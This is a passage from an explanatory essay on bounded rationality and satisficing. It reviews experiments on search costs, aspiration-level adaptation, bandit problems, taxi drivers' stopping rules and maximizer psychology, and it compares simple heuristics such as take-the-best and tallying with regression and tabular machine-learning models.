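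In *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues used this difference to test the rule. In one of their games, a player could take a sure $1 or pay $1 to learn whether a risky project was a winner. One project had a 9 per cent chance of paying $21 and the other a 76 per cent chance of paying $10. Their reservation values are $9.89 and $8.68, so an optimal player investigates the $21 project first. A player who looks one step ahead compares each project only with the sure dollar. After the cost of investigating, the expected gain is $0.80 for the $21 project and $5.84 for the $10 project, so he starts with the $10 project.

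The researchers gave 129 Harvard students ten such games. In the five where the two rules disagreed, 63 per cent of first moves followed the one-step rule and 34 per cent followed the optimal one. The students were therefore not making the full calculation, but the mistake cost them about ten cents or less in each of those five games. In the game above, starting with the long shot is worth about $7.11 and starting with the likelier project about $7.03. A defender of the cost explanation could say that working out the difference was not worth the trouble.

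A second experiment, with 388 Harvard students, was more like a real decision. Each game showed a grid of amounts of money, some negative, with eight rows and ten columns. Each row was like a television set and the columns were like its features, with the most important on the left. The students saw the first column and could uncover the other amounts one at a time before choosing a row and receiving the sum of all ten amounts in it. In one part of the experiment they had 25 minutes to play as many games as they liked, so spending longer on one game left less time for others.

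Nobody could calculate the best way to play, because it depends on 17 changing quantities, too many for a supercomputer of the time. But the researchers showed that the one-step rule would earn at least 71 per cent of what a perfect player could earn in this part of the experiment, and at least 91 per cent in another part where each game had a fixed time limit.

Gabaix and colleagues also simulated three satisficing rules. Each uncovered the amounts in a different order and stopped when a row's expected total reached a fixed level. Across 160 games, the one-step rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the average number of amounts that students uncovered, and the satisficing rules' predictions had correlations close to zero. A fall of one standard deviation in the expected benefit of looking further more than doubled the probability that a student would stop. A rise of one standard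 deviation in the value of the best row had less than a quarter of that effect.

This is compatible with the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, in which a fixed level described students' stopping well. In that experiment, the benefit of working out another sum depended only on the best amount the student had found, so someone who weighed costs would also have used a fixed level. In the grid, the benefit also depends on the other rows. If a row worth 40 cents is far ahead of them, looking further is pointless, but if it is barely ahead, looking further could change the choice. The grid is therefore better at distinguishing a fixed level from weighing costs, and the students behaved more like people weighing costs. Simon's own procedure might have done better than these three rules, since it lets the level change with experience.

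### Can a cost explain any behavior?

If an economist infers the cost of searching from when a person stops, that cost cannot explain why he stopped. The economist can say that his search costs were high if he stopped after three options, or low if he stopped after thirty. Conlisk makes this complaint about economics in general: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye."

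In the grid experiment, Gabaix and colleagues estimated the value of the students' time in advance. The advertised pay implied about $7.50 for the 25 minutes, or half a cent a second, and uncovering an amount took about one second. At that rate, a student following the one-step rule would uncover about 16 amounts in each game, but the students uncovered 26 on average. To make the rule match, the researchers had to lower the assumed cost from 0.49 cents an amount to 0.18 cents. The students would have earned more by looking less and playing more games, but if the researchers had started from the lower figure, they might have concluded that the students were spending the right amount of time on each game.

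Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, had earlier tested the one-step rule in games where players had full information, so searching took only the time and effort of thinking. The rule explained their choices better than a model of a rational player for whom thinking is effortless. That was a weak test, since hardly anyone believes that thinking is effortless. The later experiment's comparison with satisficing rules was a stronger one.

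Researchers can test a cost explanation by measuring the cost beforehand, or by changing it and predicting what people will do. Caplin and colleagues took the second approach, varying the sums and the lists, and the students' standards changed only partly as a cost explanation predicts. In both laboratories, people responded to the value of looking further but stopped at the wrong point. Claims about experts need the same kind of check. To support the claim that a commander accepted the first workable plan because time was short, researchers have to estimate what he would have lost by delaying, or observe what he does when he has more time.

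### Deciding how long to think

The manager planning her deliveries needs to know what each extra hour of thought will save, and finding that out takes thought too. Deciding how long to spend finding out takes still more thought. Conlisk writes this endless sequence as *P*, *F*(*P*), *F*²(*P*) and so on, where *P* is the original problem and each later term is the problem of how to solve the one before it. He also asks why a person who cannot solve *P* should be able to solve *F*(*P*), which is often more complicated.

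Savage had a similar worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a person bets on a remote digit of π, the classical theory requires her to work out the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected, though he could not prove it, that this would lead to paradox.

Theorists have responded to this endless series of problems in several ways. Conlisk recommends that economists study the first two and ignore the rest, on the grounds that it is sensible to ask how long to think but convoluted to ask how long to think about that. Gabaix and colleagues assume that the one-step calculation takes no time or effort, which they admit is unrealistic. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes mathematical models in which the series settles down to a limit. He doubts that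 such limits have much to do with the problems people face, because the time and effort needed to solve each further problem rise quickly while the benefit soon shrinks.

Thorstad proposes judging each level separately, so that whether a person chose the right action is a different question from whether she deliberated sensibly. In his example, a traveller sets separate limits on a hotel room's price and distance, so she rejects an excellent room that is a mile too far away and books a worse one. Her method may have been sensible even though she booked the wrong room. On this view, people face only the first few levels because they cannot deliberate about the others, and they often handle the second by noticing whether an answer feels right or doubtful.

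This seems right, and the manager's figures show why the higher levels seldom matter. Her time and the flaws in her plan together cost her $650 if she thinks for two hours, $600 for three and $625 for four. Half an hour spent choosing between these would cost $50, the most she could lose by choosing wrongly. The house seller likewise lost only $50 by setting his threshold $500 too low. A rough guess at the second level is often good enough, provided it isn't wildly wrong.

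The regress is therefore a problem mainly for the claim that people calculate the best stopping point. They could also arrive near it by habit. Similarly, under Russell and Subramanian's standard, the designer has to find the best program and the machine only runs it. For people, practice could replace the designer. Artinger and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had the chance to learn from experience came close to an optimal stopping rule.

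Conlisk allowed for this possibility but thought it depended on delicate conditions. The person must face a long series of problems that call for about the same amount of thought, and must then settle on that amount. A used-car dealer who sells hundreds of cars a year may meet these conditions, but an executive who buys one large company in her career does not.

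## How a standard of good enough is set and revised

An executive who buys only one large company in her career cannot calculate the best price to hold out for or learn it by practice. She will still have some idea of what deal would be good enough, probably from her own past results and those of similar firms.

### Past results and other people's results

Richard Cyert and James March, two American organization theorists, turned this idea into a formula in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe it, an organization's new aspiration level is a weighted sum of three things:

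A′ = *w*₁A + *w*₂P + *w*₃C

A is the old level, P is the organization's own recent performance, and C is the recent performance of comparable organizations. The weights show how much attention the organization gives to each, and here they add up to 1.

Suppose a hotel manager aims to fill 70 per cent of her rooms. She fills 60 per cent, while similar hotels fill 75 per cent. If she gives a weight of 0.5 to her old target, 0.3 to her own result and 0.2 to the result of similar hotels, her next target is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 68 per cent.

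| Year | Target | Her result | Similar hotels | Next year's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 75% | 68% |
| 2 | 68% | 64% | 75% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 72% | 77% | 71.1% |

In the second year she misses her target by four points, but the target still rises slightly because the other hotels' results raise it a little more than her own lower it. If she kept filling 64 per cent of her rooms while the others filled 75 per cent, her target would settle at 68.4 per cent and she would miss it every year. If she filled 75 per cent and the others 64 per cent, it would settle at 70.6 per cent and she would always meet it.

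In Cyert and March's theory, a firm searches for better methods when it misses its target. Artinger and colleagues explain that the firm first looks close to what it already does, then more widely, and lowers its target if it still finds nothing good enough. A hotel manager who bases her target on nearby hotels will therefore keep searching if they do better than hers, but she has no reason to start if they do worse, even if she could easily improve.

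The formula also has no term for the cost of searching. If new software made it much cheaper to try out different room prices, a maximizer who weighs costs would raise her standard immediately, but the hotel manager's target would not change until somebody's results improved.

Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, tested a similar rule in a real company. A unit's new target rose with its previous target and with how far its results had exceeded that target, as laboratory studies with management teams had already found. But the weight given to each influence on a target can change. Artinger and colleagues describe a study by Blettner and others in which news magazine publishers mostly looked at their own past performance until they came close to bankruptcy, then began to look at their competitors.

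These findings show that targets follow results, but they do not rule out maximizing. Past results are evidence of what is achievable, so a manager trying to find the best target would revise it in the same direction.

### Several goals at once

The hotel manager has a single target, but someone looking for a job may have separate targets for salary, free time and location. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory for such cases with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) presented it more formally in English.

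The chooser sets a level for each goal and decides how large a step to take when she changes it. She ranks the goals by how urgently she wants to improve them and decides which one she would relax first. If no option meets every level, she lowers the level of that goal by one step. If some option does, she raises the level of the most urgent goal she can raise without ruling out every option. She stops when she cannot raise any level this way.

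Suppose an academic has four possible jobs.

| Job | Salary | Research days a week | Journey to her partner's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $75,000 | 1 | half an hour |
| B | $70,000 | 3 | an hour and a half |
| C | $65,000 | 2 | half an hour |
| D | $65,000 | 3 | one hour |

She starts by asking for $70,000, two research days and a journey of no more than an hour. No job qualifies. Salary is the goal she would relax first, so she lowers it to $65,000, and C and D now qualify. Research is her most urgent goal, so she raises it to three days, which leaves only D. Raising any goal further would rule out D too, so she takes that job.

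The result depends heavily on how she ranks her goals. If a short journey had been more urgent than research, she would have taken C. She would have taken B if she had been most willing to accept a longer journey, and A if she had been most willing to give up research time. As with any set of separate minimums, she can also miss a good trade-off. She would have taken D even if B had paid $120,000.

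People often find it much easier to say which goal they would relax first than to work out their trade-offs properly, though a supporter of the classical theory could fairly reply that she should work them out if she can. Selten also treated the resources used in deciding as a goal, so she could, for example, limit the search to one month without putting a price on her time.

There is some evidence that people set a separate level for each attribute. Artinger and colleagues report that Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked the eye movements of people choosing between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with separate levels predicted what they did much more closely than one based on expected utility. When shoppers found a packet that met every level, they looked at a little more information about it and then stopped. The levels in this model were fixed, so the result does not test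 Selten's account of how people revise them.

### Standards that are too low or out of reach

People often use "satisficing" to mean having low standards. Bendor (2010) complains in *Bounded Rationality and Politics* that researchers do much the same, and that hardly any have noticed that a standard set without calculation can also be too high. This omission is serious because the house seller could lose far more by asking too much than by asking too little.

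A standard can be too high or too low in a *bandit problem*, where people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain results. *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic* (Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, 2009) applies a mathematical model of satisficing to such problems. In the model, satisficing leads to the best possible behavior in the long run in one class of these problems, and to sensible but suboptimal behavior in the rest.

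A commuter with two routes to work shows how satisficing can either find the best option or fall short of it. He is satisfied if he arrives on time, and he changes route whenever he is late. If one route is always on time, he will eventually find it and stay with it, which is the best he can do. If instead one route is on time on 90 per cent of days and the other on 60 per cent, he will use the better route for 10 days on average before switching, and the worse one for 2.5 days. He therefore uses the better route 80 per cent of the time and arrives on time on 84 per cent of days. Always using the better route would raise that to 90 per cent.

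His standard of never being late is out of reach, so he never settles on a route. If he only wanted to be on time half the days, he would settle on whichever route he tried first, and might be late two days in five for the rest of his career. A standard of 75 per cent would work well, because only the better route meets it.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a rule that behaves in a similar way. It gives each option a value equal to

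(share of past choices that went to this option) × (its average result − aspiration level)

and picks the option with the highest value. If an option beats the level, its value is positive and grows as the chooser uses it more, so he stays with it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and using an option more makes its value worse. The chooser then keeps going back to options he has neglected. For a commuter who demands 100 per cent, the values balance when he uses the better route 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × (0.9 − 1) and 0.2 × (0.6 − 1) are both −0.08. He ends up with the same split as before.

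Shinriki and colleagues simulated this rule 1,000 times with eight options, each with a randomly chosen probability of success. When the level was halfway between the probabilities of the best and second-best options, the rule soon settled on a good choice. When the level was 100 per cent, its losses compared with always choosing the best option kept growing at a steady rate. Lowering the level as evidence built up about which option was best reduced these losses.

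The halfway level is of little use as advice, because anyone who knows it already knows which option is best. It is more practical to lower the level when experience shows it is too high, as Simon proposed. Shinriki and colleagues tested this approach only where each try either succeeds or fails and the probabilities never change, and they have not proved that their way of lowering the level is the best.

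An impossible standard also does less harm if the chooser has a good fallback. In *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2022) designed a method that switches to a standard maximizing procedure when no option seems good enough. If the standard is out of reach, losses grow only logarithmically, so going from 1,000 tries to 10,000 adds about as much loss as going from 100 to 1,000.

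People may not react to high standards as these rules do. In the laboratory experiments in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, participants given a high aspiration level stayed with familiar options more often than other participants, and explored more narrowly when they explored. A manager who sets an extremely ambitious target to make her staff try new things could therefore lead them to try fewer.

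### When taxi drivers go home

Taxi drivers who choose their own hours need a standard for when to stop work. In 1997, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers stop once they have earned a target amount for the day. This looks like a mistake. A driver with a target of $300 works ten hours on a slow day that brings in $30 an hour and six hours on a busy day that brings in $50 an hour, so he earns $600 in 16 hours. He would earn $640 if he worked eight hours each day, and $680 if he worked six hours on the slow day and ten on the busy one.

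The target is only a mistake if the driver can tell which days will stay busy. If a good morning doesn't predict a good afternoon, the next hour is worth the same however much he has already earned, and his monthly income depends only on how many hours he works. Artinger and colleagues report that drivers' hourly earnings were barely predictable in their 2020 study. They compared two utility-based models with four satisficing rules and found that the satisficing rules best predicted when the vast majority of drivers would stop. Some drivers stopped after a fixed number of hours and others after earning a fixed amount.

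A study of when drivers stop work suggests that they choose a target that experience has shown to give a reasonable balance between income and free time. This is a guess, because the study did not test how drivers set their targets.

Other evidence conflicts with this. In a 2015 paper, the economist Henry Farber analysed records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to respond more. If Farber is right, fixed income targets are mostly a beginner's rule, and experience moves drivers towards maximizing, as the cost explanation would predict. The two studies are hard to reconcile, and how to interpret them depends largely on how well experienced drivers can predict a busy evening.

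### People who always want the best

Some people seem to set high standards for almost everything. The American psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002). It asks people how far they agree, for example, that they never settle for second best or that they look out for a better job even when they like their current one. In seven samples, people with high scores tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to depression and regret. They also compared themselves with other people more. In Cyert and March's formula, this would mean giving more weight to other people's results, which would keep people with successful friends below their target.

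In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed an initial sample of 548 graduating students from 11 colleges and universities as they looked for their first job. Those with high maximizing scores found jobs with starting salaries about 20 per cent higher, averaging $44,515 compared with $37,085. However, they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search.

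This study can't show that maximizing makes people richer and sadder, because the researchers did not make anyone a maximizer. Ambitious students may have gone after better-paid work, and anxious ones may have searched harder and enjoyed the search less. The link with unhappiness also varies between countries. ModelThinkers, a website about decision-making, summarizes a later study by Schwartz in which maximizers reported lower well-being in the United States and Western Europe. In China they felt more regret, but their well-being was no lower.

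There is also a problem with what the questionnaire measures. Bendor criticizes Schwartz and colleagues for overlooking the theory of optimal search. Under that theory, someone who cannot stop looking may be bad at maximizing.

In *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) introduced a questionnaire that focused on wanting the best. Its scores did not correlate with life satisfaction. In the same year, Nenkov and colleagues, including Schwartz, found that the original scale combines high standards, searching through many alternatives and difficulty deciding. Rim and colleagues (2011) found that searching and difficulty deciding were associated with lower well-being, while high standards were associated with higher well-being. High standards should therefore do little harm to a student who wants an excellent job and accepts one when she finds it.

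## When simple rules do better than full analysis

According to the environment explanation, a person who stops early sometimes loses nothing, because a fuller analysis would have led her to a worse choice. Researchers judge a rule's ecological rationality, or fit with its environment, by comparing it with alternatives on a measure of success, such as profit or accurate prediction. Evidence that people adjust a rule to their surroundings is weaker. Artinger and colleagues report that used-car dealers hold a price for less time where there are more people and more dealerships nearby, which they take as a sign of ecological rationality. But a dealer who calculated costs and benefits exactly might well do the same, since he would learn sooner in a busy market that a price is too high.

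### Bias and variance

Suppose a shop manager wants to know how many extra sales a day a new window display brings in. The true answer is 1, but she doesn't know that. Each day she compares sales with the usual figure, but sales vary for many other reasons, so one day's reading has a variance of 9 and is typically off by about 3. She could ignore the readings and always guess 0, assuming that the display does nothing. Or she could test the display for *n* days and average the readings.

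To compare the two methods, statisticians square the gap between prediction and outcome and average it over all the samples she might have drawn. This error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of a method's estimates across samples. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. Noise is the error that remains even for someone who knows the truth. If the manager is predicting tomorrow's reading, noise adds 9 to the error of any method, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

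Always guessing 0 has a bias of 1 and no variance, because the guess never changes, so its error is 1. The average has no bias and a variance of 9/*n* after *n* days. After four days its error is 2.25, more than double that of always guessing 0. The two errors are equal after nine days, and from then on the average is better.

The crude guess does well here because it happens to be close to the truth. If the display brought in 3 extra sales a day, guessing 0 would have a squared error of 9, and the average would be better after two days. The manager can't tell which case she is in, because she would need to know the true answer to work out her bias. Artinger and colleagues make the same point about uncertainty in general, and conclude that researchers have to test rules against each other on cases not used to fit them.

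Under risk, the outcomes and their probabilities are known and need no estimating, so a simple rule cannot reduce variance and can only add bias. This is why Artinger and colleagues accept optimizing as the standard for such decisions.

The formula holds exactly only for squared error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance combine by multiplication when a prediction is scored only as right or wrong. If the manager only has to decide whether the display helps at all, an estimate of 4 leads her to the same answer as an estimate of 1. Many comparisons of simple and elaborate rules count right and wrong answers, so the formula explains why a simple rule can win but does not predict by how much.

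### Take-the-best

The best-known rule in this research is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced in 1996. It is a way to judge which of two options scores higher on some measure when the scores are unknown. Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality: Models of Fast and Frugal Inference*, illustrates it with the question of whether Bremen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants. A person who does not know the populations may still know facts related to a city's size, which psychologists call cues, such as whether it is a state capital or has a football team in the top league. The rule has four steps.

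1. Rank the cues by validity, the share of correct answers each gives on its own.
2. Compare the two options on the highest-ranked cue.
3. If the cue favours one of them, choose it and stop.
4. Otherwise go to the next cue, and guess if none is left.

Suppose a person has to pick the larger of two German cities. If she has heard of only one, she picks that one and considers nothing else. If she has heard of both Bremen and Heidelberg, she correctly picks Bremen because it had a team in the top soccer league and Heidelberg did not, without checking whether either is a state capital.

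Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated millions of people with different gaps in their knowledge and had each compare the cities' populations in pairs. Five rival methods added up all the cues, including multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data. Take-the-best used less than a third of the information on average and was at least as accurate as every rival. A simulated person who had heard of 60 of the cities did better than one who had heard of all 83, because people tend to have heard of large cities, and someone who recognizes every city can't use recognition as a clue.

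That may be true only of subjects in which larger things tend to be better known. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore ran tests on eight subjects in which recognition could not help, such as death rates in Los Angeles districts and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Take-the-best tied with regression in four, trailed it by one or two percentage points in two, and by six and nine points in the other two. This is respectable for a rule that bases each decision on one reason, but it does not support the claim that ignoring information improves decisions.

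Better support came in 1999, when Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published a comparison of prediction methods on 20 datasets. According to Artinger and colleagues, regression was more accurate on the cases the methods had learned from, while take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. One would expect this if the regression weights partly reflected chance features of the first set of cases. Accuracy on new cases is what matters, because people seldom need to predict outcomes they already know.

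### When one reason is enough

Regression is a linear model, meaning that it multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the top cue favours Bremen, Bremen leads by 4, and the other two cues together can take back at most 3. The linear model has to choose Bremen, just as take-the-best does. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the general condition, which is that each weight must be larger than the sum of all the smaller ones:

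*w*ⱼ > *w*ⱼ₊₁ + *w*ⱼ₊₂ + … + *w*ₙ for every cue *j* before the last

Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 meet this condition, but weights of 4, 3 and 2 do not, because the two lower weights add up to more than the top one. When the condition holds and both methods rank the cues in the same order, they make the same choices and have the same bias. Take-the-best then does better when data are scarce, because the order of the cues is easier to estimate than their exact weights.

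Özgür Simsek examined 51 real datasets, ranging from house prices to professors' salaries. In half of them, a linear model and a rule that decides on the first cue to separate the options gave the same answer for 90 per cent of pairs. Deciding on one reason therefore often loses little accuracy. But when two methods agree on 90 per cent of pairs, their accuracy can differ by at most ten percentage points, so these comparisons are usually close.

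The number of cues matters too. Martignon and colleagues showed that take-the-best does better on average when there are few cues relative to the number of options, and that a weighted sum does better when there are many. They count information as scarce when there are fewer than log₂*N* cues for *N* options. For the 20 Los Angeles districts, that threshold is about four cues, and the researchers had 15. Regression's two clear wins were on datasets like this one, with many cues relative to the number of options.

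### Customers, elections and banks

A shop that sends out catalogues needs to know which customers are likely to buy again. Many marketing managers use the *hiatus rule*. They choose a number of days, say 270, and expect further purchases only from customers who have bought something within that time. They treat the rest as lost. The rule ignores how often a customer used to buy and how much she spent, so someone who shops only every December would count as lost each autumn.

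Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) set out to show that a statistical model of customers' behavior would beat this rule. On data from three industries, the hiatus rule predicted as well as the model or better, a result that carries more weight because the researchers had hoped for the opposite. In 2018, Artinger, von Wangenheim, Gigerenzer and a fourth researcher used 60 datasets from many fields to compare the rule with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The hiatus rule was the best single method for predicting future events, even though the other methods could use all the available information. Its advantage was clearest in smaller samples.

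The hiatus rule matches a linear model when the weight on the time since the last purchase exceeds all the other weights combined. A customer who has not bought for two years has probably left, however loyal she once was.

Another simple rule, *tallying*, counts the cues for and against and gives each the same weight. Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006) used it to forecast which early-stage ventures would succeed. A venture counted as promising if it had enough cues in its favour and few enough against it. The rule was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a linear model.

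The historian Allan Lichtman uses tallying to forecast American presidential elections. He asks 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sitting president is running, and predicts that the party in power will lose if six or more answers go against it. Artinger and colleagues credit him with correctly predicting every election from 1984 to 2020, including Donald Trump's win in 2016, when most forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to win. In 2024 he wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win.

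His earlier record also depends on what counts as a success. In 2000 his method pointed to Al Gore, who won the popular vote but not the presidency. In 2016 it pointed to Trump, who won the presidency but not the popular vote, so one of the two predictions was a miss under either definition. Because there were only ten elections in that period and several were easy to call, neither his record nor one further miss is strong evidence about whether tallying works.

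*Fast-and-frugal trees* sort cases into two groups by asking a few questions in a fixed order. For each question except the last, one answer classifies the case and the other leads to the next question. Either answer to the last question classifies the case. A tree with three questions therefore has four possible endings, while a full tree, which asks all three questions in every case, has eight.

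Aikman and colleagues (2021) built such a tree for the Bank of England to identify banks at risk of failing. The first question is whether a bank's leverage ratio, its capital as a share of its assets, is below 4.1 per cent. If so, the tree classes the bank as vulnerable. If not, the next question concerns the market value of its capital, and the last compares its loans with its deposits. A bad result on any question is enough to class a bank as vulnerable, however well it does on the others, so this arrangement misses as few weak banks as possible but raises more false alarms.

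In tests, a decision tree built by statistical methods alone predicted which banks were vulnerable better than logistic regression did. A tree did better still when an expert chose the questions, their order and the exit points, and statistical methods set only the thresholds. One would expect a simple rule to do well here, because few large banks fail and the data are therefore scarce. But the expert also used knowledge that was not in the data, so the success of that tree is partly evidence for expertise and only partly for simplicity.

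### Dividing money equally

Investors also have to estimate many quantities from too little data. Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of expected return and risk. His method requires the average return and variance of every asset, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. That is 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Dividing the money equally among the assets requires none of these estimates.

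DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared dividing money equally among assets, as Markowitz did with his own retirement savings, with Markowitz's method and a range of modern versions of it. They gave each method ten years of data, and none of the elaborate ones consistently beat equal shares. With 25 assets, Markowitz's original method would need about 250 years of data to do better, and with 50 assets about 500. Few of the companies would last that long, so an investor could not simply wait for more data.

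Artinger and colleagues observe that equal division is not satisficing, because it involves neither search nor an aspiration level. Take-the-best does involve search, but only through facts about two options the chooser already has, whereas Simon's house seller decides when to stop looking for more options. The bias-variance argument applies when people have to predict how well an option will turn out, as commanders, doctors and executives generally do. It gives the seller no reason to stop before seeing one more offer, since he knows what each offer is worth and can turn it down. The contests are therefore much better evidence for stopping early when evaluating an option than for looking at few options.

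### What happens with more data

Gigerenzer helped run the contests on 20 and 60 datasets and build the bank tree. People who have spent their careers defending simple rules may unintentionally choose tests that favor those rules. In the 20-dataset contest, for example, the researchers reduced every measurement to "high" or "low" by splitting it at the median, so regression could not tell a house slightly above the median size from an enormous one.

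In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) used the full measurements from 63 datasets to compare tallying, take-the-best and a rule that always uses the same single cue with logistic regression and decision trees. They varied the number of examples from which each method learned. With few examples, tallying performed best and logistic regression worst. With many, tallying fell behind, but take-the-best stayed surprisingly close to the more complex methods. Artinger and colleagues, who are sympathetic to simple rules, accept that the advantage of these rules vanishes as the sample grows.

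In reviews released by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the study, one reviewer objected that the rival methods were too weak for the comparison to mean much. Simsek and Buckmann responded by rerunning the comparison with a support vector machine, a more powerful method, whose settings they tuned for each case. Tallying beat it on average only with seven or fewer examples. Take-the-best did as well as the support vector machine or slightly worse at most sample sizes. Results also varied widely by dataset, with simple rules winning consistently on some and the support vector machine winning at every sample size on others.

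*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) later compared simple rules with other methods, including support vector machines and random forests, on 56 datasets. On average, the simple rules were a few percentage points behind the best method. They are therefore not generally the best choice for someone who can easily run any method, but a person who has to decide quickly from memory loses little by using one.

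### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

The shop manager can compromise between ignoring her readings and trusting them completely by multiplying their average by a fraction *w* between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards 0. Her error is then (1 − *w*)² + *w*² × 9/*n*, where the first part comes from bias and the second from variance. The best fraction is *n*/(*n* + 9), which gives an error of 9/(*n* + 9).

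| Days of testing | Error of always guessing 0 | Error of the average | Error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The mixture is better than both methods at every sample size. Parpart, Jones and Love argue in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that the same is true of simple rules and regression. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a reasoner assumes before seeing the data, and the stronger it is, the less the data can change the reasoner's conclusions. Parpart and colleagues began with a version of regression that assumes the weights are probably small and the direction of each cue is known. As they made this prior stronger, all the weights shrank and their ratios approached 1, so that in the limit every cue counted equally, as in tallying. They proved that take-the-best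 is also the limit of a Bayesian model with an infinitely strong prior.

They then ran the first of these models on the 20 datasets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every dataset and at every sample size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when both had the direction of each cue in advance. Tallying regained its advantage only when the methods had to learn the directions from the data, because regression sometimes got them wrong. They conclude that simple rules succeed because their assumptions suit the environment, and that leaving information out has no value of its own.

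This conflicts with Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton's 2009 claim that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" even if thinking were free. Parpart and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least in principle, because Good's principle implies that free information cannot be expected to hurt someone who gives it the right weight.

In practice the right weight is hard to know, because the shop manager needs the true effect of the display to work out her best fraction. If she halved the average every time, her error after four days would be 0.81, lower than with either of her original methods. After 36 days it would be 0.31, higher than if she had trusted the average. A person who has only a few cases and no idea how strong her prior should be may still do best with a simple rule. The environment explanation can therefore still account for why people use such rules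 despite this objection, but it then depends partly on what people do not know, which brings it closer to the limits explanation.

### Models that have learned from other data

A decision-maker can learn a suitable prior from other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, who does not have to crash into thousands of utility poles to learn to steer around them. The expert who designed the best bank tree had a similar advantage over the statistical methods. An ordinary regression lacks this advantage because it starts afresh with each dataset.

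Tabular foundation models are machine-learning systems that make predictions from a table of data after extensive training on other data. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on many artificial datasets. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) concludes that it has learned a simple model of how statistics work in small samples. If simple rules do better mainly because more complex methods overreact to small samples, such a system should remove much of the simple rules' advantage.

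Simple methods were still competitive on small datasets in 2024. In *PMLBmini*, Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) compared logistic regression with neural networks and software that automatically searches for a good model, using 44 datasets of up to 500 cases. The more complex methods often did not do appreciably better.

Evidence on TabPFN itself is mixed. In *MultiTab* (2025), a comparison on 42 datasets, it beat a strong neural network called ModernNCA more often than it lost, but its wins were usually small and ModernNCA's were often larger. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes results for a newer version, TabPFN-3, and for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher in predicting diabetes (0.842 to 0.828), heart disease and breast cancer, though these leads were small compared with the variation in the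 scores. It scored lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792). Hospital collections of this sort are usually much larger than the other three datasets, so these results are roughly what one would expect if knowledge from elsewhere helps most when data are scarce.

These contests compare learning systems with one another and do not test take-the-best or the hiatus rule, so they are only indirect evidence about the environment explanation. They also suggest that the fit between method and environment matters for large models as well as for simple rules. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* recommends developing several versions, each trained on different artificial data to suit a particular class of problem, instead of one general-purpose version.

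A better prior or a larger sample does not help much if the future differs from the past. The bias-variance formula assumes that new cases come from the same stable population as the old ones, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore applies much better to the shop manager, whose display has a fixed effect, than to Savage's picnic or a general facing a new kind of weapon. When conditions change, a simple rule may hold up well because it is not finely tuned to the old ones. But it can also fail completely if the one cue it relies on stops being informative, whereas a rule that uses several cues would still have the others.

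## How fire and military commanders choose a course of action

The contests between simple and elaborate rules ran on computers, using data already collected and without time pressure. The officer in charge at a burning building has to choose while the fire grows, often without any figures. In 1985, the American psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began asking such officers how they choose. The US Army paid for the research because its commanders also have to decide quickly with lives at stake.

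*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers said that in most cases they had thought of one course of action and taken it, and they did not feel that they had been making decisions. The researchers had expected officers in a hurry to compare two options instead of many, a hypothesis they had considered radical.

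### From recognizing a situation to acting on it

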